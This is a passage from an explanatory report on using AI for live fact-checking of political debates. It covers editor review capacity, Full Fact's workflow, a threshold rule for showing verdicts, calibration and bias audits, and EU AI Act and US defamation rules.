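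An editor who has to approve every verdict can become a bottleneck. Verum Signal averaged 54 verdicts in each debate it covered in full. If one editor took 45 seconds over each, that would be about 40 minutes of work in a 90-minute debate. If claims arrived at random, each verdict would wait 18 seconds on average for the editor to be free, then another 45 for the decision. At two minutes each, the work would take 108 minutes, so the broadcaster would need two editors. At that pace, LiveFC's 691 verdicts would need 16 editors.

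In forty-five seconds, an editor can compare the transcript with the audio, confirm who spoke and find the quoted figure on the cited page, but can't look for a better source. The editor could confirm that the state licensing list shows nine hospital closures without learning that the hospital association counts fourteen. Approval is therefore a much better safeguard against transcription, speaker and matching errors than against gaps in the evidence. A hurried editor may also approve whatever looks plausible, as many people did in experiments with AI verdicts.

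### Full Fact's live team

The most careful arrangement is Full Fact's, which normally puts four to ten fact-checkers on a live event, all working in one shared document. One person transcribes claims as the speakers make them, with help from an AI transcript, and gives each claim its own row. Several others look into the claims and add notes or verdicts, starting with those the charity's software has flagged as possible repeats. At least two editors decide which claims to write up and review the text before it is published. Another colleague looks for chances to ask politicians or their staff for a correction, which none of the automated systems do.

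Fact-checkers do most of the work beforehand. During the 2024 election campaign, more than a dozen fact-checkers and volunteers kept a second document of claims they expected to hear again, each with a verdict and sources. By polling day it was 22,785 words long. Reading it all would take about an hour and a half, so it is useful in a debate only if the team already knows its contents or can search it quickly.

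Preparation doesn't help with every claim. In a 2022 party conference speech, Liz Truss said that no prime minister before her had attended a comprehensive school. A fact-checker immediately contacted her predecessors' schools and found that Theresa May had attended one too. The fact-checker also had to confirm that May's school had already become a comprehensive when she was there. A web search might have turned up the school's name without showing that the date mattered.

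Even with this many people, Full Fact published only about one post every three minutes during the first debate between Sunak and Starmer. It covered nine debates and other television events in that campaign, but says it doesn't always have the resources to check live as often as it would like. Its account gives no error rate for the live posts, so it is a good benchmark for how much care a live verdict needs but not for how accurate the verdict will be.

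### What speed does to standards

Speed can change which verdicts fact-checkers are able to give. In *The limits of live fact-checking* (2023), Steen Steensen, Bente Kalsnes and Oscar Westlund studied this at Faktisk.no, a Norwegian fact-checking organisation, during the 2021 parliamentary election campaign. They observed the newsroom, held interviews and analysed the published texts.

The researchers found that Faktisk.no used several strategies to reconcile the pace of breaking news with the slower work of fact-checking. Together, these strategies pushed it towards confirming what people already believed, and towards dominant views of which information is important and reliable. The researchers warn that fact-checkers who work this way may stop challenging political elites and start confirming what those elites already think.

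This study covers one organisation in one campaign, so other newsrooms may respond to speed differently. But the explanation is plausible, because a fact-checker with two minutes will use an official figure that is easy to find, and Full Fact's quick verdicts on new claims usually come from data its staff already know where to find. For Reyes's claim about rural hospitals, the quickest source is the state licensing list, but Governor Hale's state government decides what counts as a closure on that list. A live check would probably use Hale's definition without anyone having considered the alternative, and software that favours official websites would do the same much faster.

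One remedy is to prepare for disputes about definitions as well as particular claims. Before the debate, a newsroom could write an entry explaining why the state and the hospital association count closures differently.

Human fact-checkers also make presentation mistakes when they work live. *How PolitiFact handled fact-checking live for the first time* describes one from a State of the Union address. Between sections of the speech, PolitiFact inserted a related claim that it had rated false, and readers thought the rating applied to what the president had just said.

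A more recent example comes from cable television. DePaolo (2026), in *MS NOW Dumps Out of Trump's UN Speech for Fact Check*, describes how the channel cut away from President Trump's speech to the United Nations on September 22 after about 20 minutes. Its anchor, Stephanie Ruhle, then disputed several of his claims. Her replies varied in quality:

| Trump's claim | Ruhle's reply | How well it answers the claim |
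|---|---|---|
| Foreign entities have committed $21 trillion to the US | The White House's own website lists $11.2 trillion, in non-binding pledges | Well: it gives a figure and a source |
| Between 22 and 37 ships a day are leaving the Strait of Hormuz | Reuters counted 17 commodity vessels over the weekend | Partly: the two counts may cover different ships and days |
| He has settled eight wars | In the same speech he contemplated annihilating a country | Poorly: it doesn't address whether the eight wars ended |

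An editor with a few minutes could have cut the reply about the wars and clarified the one about the ships. This would have delayed the check, but by much less than waiting for a full article. PBS News' *Fact-checking Trump's speech to the 2026 United Nations General Assembly* (2026) appeared at 5:37 that afternoon, more than five hours after DePaolo had reported on Ruhle's check.

### When a verdict is worth showing

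Whoever reviews the verdicts needs a rule for when to show one. Let *p* be the probability that a verdict is right, B the benefit of showing it if it is right, and C the harm of showing it if it is wrong. If showing nothing counts as zero, the average value of showing the verdict is:

*p*B − (1 − *p*)C

This is above zero when *p*(B + C) is greater than C, so the system should show a verdict only when:

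*p* > C / (B + C)

If a wrong verdict does four times as much harm as a right one does good, more than 80 percent of verdicts must be right for them to do more good than harm overall. At 75 percent accuracy, every four verdicts would bring, on average, three units of benefit and four of harm.

Experiments don't settle what the ratio should be. In He and colleagues' first experiment, a correct "false" verdict lowered trust in a false headline by 0.78 points, and a mistaken one lowered trust in a true headline by 0.96. With those numbers as B and C, the bar is only 55 percent. The case for 80 percent depends on harms the experiment didn't measure, such as wrongly accusing a candidate in front of a large audience, or leading viewers to ignore later correct verdicts. These seem serious enough to justify a ratio of at least four, but that is a judgement. A broadcaster should publish its ratio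 before the debate so that nobody can accuse it of adjusting the bar to suit a candidate.

Showing nothing can also do harm, because some viewers take a missing verdict as approval. If that harm is S, the bar falls to (C − S) / (B + C). If C is four times B and S is half of B, the bar is 70 percent. A notice that most claims have not been checked might reduce S without the extra wrong verdicts that a lower bar would let through.

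The rule works only if the system's confidence is calibrated. A system that reports 90 percent confidence but is right 75 percent of the time would pass the 80 percent bar and do more harm than good.

Developers need many past verdicts to rule this out. Suppose 85 out of 100 verdicts above the bar were right in earlier debates. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 77 to 91 percent, so the true figure could still be too low. If 340 out of 400 were right, the interval would narrow to 81 to 88 percent. At Verum Signal's pace, collecting 400 verdicts would take about eight debates. Developers should also check verdicts just above the bar separately, since easy claims can raise the average.

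The same arithmetic can help decide which verdicts need an editor. Suppose an editor does no better than the participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment, who accepted 73 percent of right verdicts and 36 percent of wrong ones. With C at four times B, and ignoring the cost of the delay, sending a verdict to the editor is worth:

0.73*p*B − 0.36(1 − *p*) × 4B

Comparing this with the value of showing the verdict at once gives a rule with three outcomes:

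| Chance that the verdict is right | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Above about 90% | Show it at once |
| Between about 66% and 90% | Send it to an editor |
| Below about 66% | Show nothing |

Even a fairly unreliable editor is therefore worth having for most verdicts near the 80 percent confidence threshold. A better editor would widen the range of confidence in which review is worthwhile, in both directions. But until a system's verdicts at 90 percent confidence have proved right 90 percent of the time in real debates, it is safest to send every verdict to an editor.

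The harm of a wrong verdict probably rises as an election approaches, because a correction that would have had months to reach people in July has almost no time the night before the vote. If C doubled to eight times B, the bar would rise from 80 to 89 percent. The benefit of a correct verdict may also rise, since viewers are about to use what they learn, and if both doubled, the bar would stay at 80 percent. The bar should still rise if the harm grows faster than the benefit, which seems likely when there is no time to fix a mistake.

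A wrong verdict about voting procedures, such as one that disputes a correct statement about when polls close, would be especially harmful. Election officials may also have less help correcting such errors than before. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that the US government has cut back its support for these officials, including its work spreading accurate information about elections. A live system should probably leave claims about voting procedures to people.

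### What an audit should publish

Outsiders can't judge whether a system meets its own bar unless the company or broadcaster publishes the right figures. A useful audit would include at least these:

| Measure | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Error rates | The share of true claims disputed and false claims supported, for each party and topic |
| Blind sample | Fact-checkers' ratings of randomly chosen claims, made without seeing the system's verdicts |
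| Abstentions | The share of selected claims that got no verdict, for each party and topic |
| Delays | The typical delay and the longest ones |
| Corrections | How many there were, how long they took, and how many people saw the mistake and the correction |

An outsider should choose the sample after the debate, so the company can't take extra care over the claims it knows people will check. The sample should include abstentions and sentences the system didn't select, as well as published verdicts. The fact-checkers should work from a transcript with the candidates' names and parties removed where possible, although many claims will still reveal the speaker.

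A fair system doesn't have to dispute the same number of claims from each party. The International Fact-Checking Network made a similar point about human fact-checkers in its transparency report for 2020. Parties rarely produce the same number of checkable claims, so the network asks members to choose claims mainly by reach and importance and to avoid false balance. An audit should therefore compare the system's error rates on each party's claims, not the number of claims it disputes.

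Detecting a difference in those rates takes a large sample. Suppose a system wrongly disputes 10 percent of one party's true claims and 15 percent of the other's. An audit would need about 680 true claims from each party to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Verum Signal's 1,212 ratings from the whole autumn season would be too few, even with false claims included. Also splitting the results by topic would take several seasons of data, or a shared test that many systems run on the same debates.

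Abstentions can hide unequal treatment even when no verdict is wrong. Suppose Hale and Reyes each make 20 false claims. The system disputes 16 of Reyes's claims and eight of Hale's, and gives no verdict on the rest. Every verdict is right, yet viewers see twice as many "disputed" labels for Reyes.

Counting corrections without counting how many people saw them also makes a system look better than it is. If 900,000 people see a wrong verdict during a broadcast and 4,500 later read a note on a website, the correction has reached at most half a percent of those viewers. Announcing the correction before the broadcast ends or showing it at the start of the next debate would reach far more people.

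### How much of the work to give to software

Some people who build fact-checking software think humans will soon supervise it instead of checking claims themselves. Caulfield (2026) argues this in *Manual fact-checking is over*, based on his experience with an agent he built (a program that carries out a series of steps without further instructions). Overnight, it wrote a fact-check for each of 82 photos circulating on X, and he judged the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do".

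One photo supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the PlayStation 2 version of a video game. The agent identified Xbox copies of the same game on the shelf behind them and found that the Xbox edition was not released until June 2005, which few human fact-checkers would have thought to check. It also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years.

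Caulfield expects that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely AI-driven process that handles claims in batches. He also says the agent's work "requires human validation". His examples are impressive, but he selected them himself and gives no error rate for the 82 checks. Many of the checks drew on older fact-checks, and the agent had all night to work, while a system checking a live debate has about a minute.

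His results therefore support using AI before a debate much more strongly than letting it publish verdicts during one. A newsroom covering a race for governor could have an agent research both candidates' speeches for weeks, then have journalists check the findings and build a document like Full Fact's. This could also fill the gap that left Squash with nothing to show at state events. If Reyes repeated his claim about hospitals during the debate, a journalist would already have approved the answer.

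Other journalists want to keep AI in a supporting role. In October 2025, members of the International Press Institute unanimously backed a resolution in which they welcomed AI tools for reporting and investigations but put human-made journalism first (IPI, 2025). The Croatian fact-checkers at Faktograf (2025) have written their own AI code, which ties its use to transparency and professional ethics.

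Fact-checkers also have a financial reason to worry. In *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026), Angie Drobnic Holan, the IFCN's director, says that AI-generated summaries have undercut fact-checking organisations' business models. Self-interest doesn't make the argument wrong. AI systems often rely on published fact-checks, so they will have less to draw on if they put fact-checkers out of business.

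Critics object to live verdicts on politicians regardless of who writes them. After the UN speech, Fox News host Trace Gallagher argued that a channel should show a speech in full and analyse it afterwards, according to Townhall's *Liberal Host Gets Wrecked for Screwing Up a Fact-Check During Trump's* (2026). A guest, Shirin Yadegar, said a channel should interrupt everyone or no one. Gallagher also said MS NOW had to correct its own fact-check on air, but only partisan outlets seem to have reported this.

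Yadegar's objection is strong because choosing whose speech to check is a political choice. Software could partly meet it by making it much easier to check every candidate the same way. Gallagher's objection is harder to meet, but a broadcaster could leave the speech uninterrupted and show verdicts on a second screen or during a break.

Some communication scholars have a more fundamental objection. They question whether fact-checking has a sound basis for its claims to knowledge, a criticism that Suomalainen, Nykanen and colleagues (2025) examine in *Fact-checking in journalism*. An official-looking label can make a disputed judgement look like a settled fact. This is a good reason to show "State list: 9 closed. Hospital association: 14" instead of "False", but a much weaker reason to show nothing, because many political claims have a clear answer that voters would want to know.

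### Which rules apply

The main professional standard for fact-checkers is voluntary. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* lists the rules that member organisations agree to follow, and independent assessors judge applicants against 31 criteria. The code doesn't mention AI. Several of its rules would still be demanding for a live system:

- Check every key part of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one is relevant.
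- Use primary sources where suitable ones exist.
- Set out the evidence for the claim as well as the evidence against it.
- Try to contact the person who made the claim, where possible.
- Seek as far as possible to make sure that people who saw a mistake also see the correction.

A candidate on stage can't answer a fact-checker's questions, and the code allows publication when no reply comes in time. But a broadcaster could ask both campaigns for a contact who will supply sources during the debate. The pop-up has no room for evidence on both sides, so it would need to link to a page that presents it.

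The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use AI to write text informing the public about politics to label it as AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. This rule has applied since August 2, 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

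Under European Commission guidelines (2026), review means that someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks its accuracy. Cursory approval doesn't count, nor does review by another AI system. A broadcaster would therefore still have to label a verdict if an editor clicked "approve" after a glance, or if the system published it before the review. The exception to the labelling duty also no longer applies if the software makes a substantive change to a verdict after an editor has approved it.

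The guidelines also require more than a notice at the start when people are likely to miss the beginning. A broadcaster showing unreviewed AI verdicts would probably need to keep the notice on screen or repeat it throughout the debate.

The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those meant to influence elections or how people vote. The European Commission's *Recital 62* cites the risks of outside interference with the right to vote and of harm to democracy and the rule of law. Whether live fact-checking counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by a democracy organisation, quotes draft guidelines that cover a system only if its purpose is to sway voters, not if it merely has that effect.

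The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of high-risk systems, including tools for targeting political advertising, chatbots that promote a candidate and apps that recommend a party to voters. It excludes neutral chatbots that give voting information and systems that monitor what elected officials do in parliament. None of the examples is about fact-checking. A neutral fact-checking system that covers all candidates would probably not be high-risk, but one that a campaign built to discredit its opponent in front of voters probably would be.

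The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026, so this could change. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for such systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market by then will have to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it later.

Liability for a false verdict depends mostly on national law. For the labelling exception, the Commission's guidelines require a named person or organisation to hold ultimate legal responsibility for what appears, with contact details that the public can easily find. In *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, Steigenberger writes for the British press regulator IPSO that its code covers all published content, whatever tools the publisher used.

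In the United States, a politician who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, a standard the Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). This protects a newsroom that makes an honest mistake on a live broadcast. It might protect a broadcaster less well if the broadcaster kept showing the system's verdicts after its own audit had found that the system wrongly disputed a quarter of true claims.
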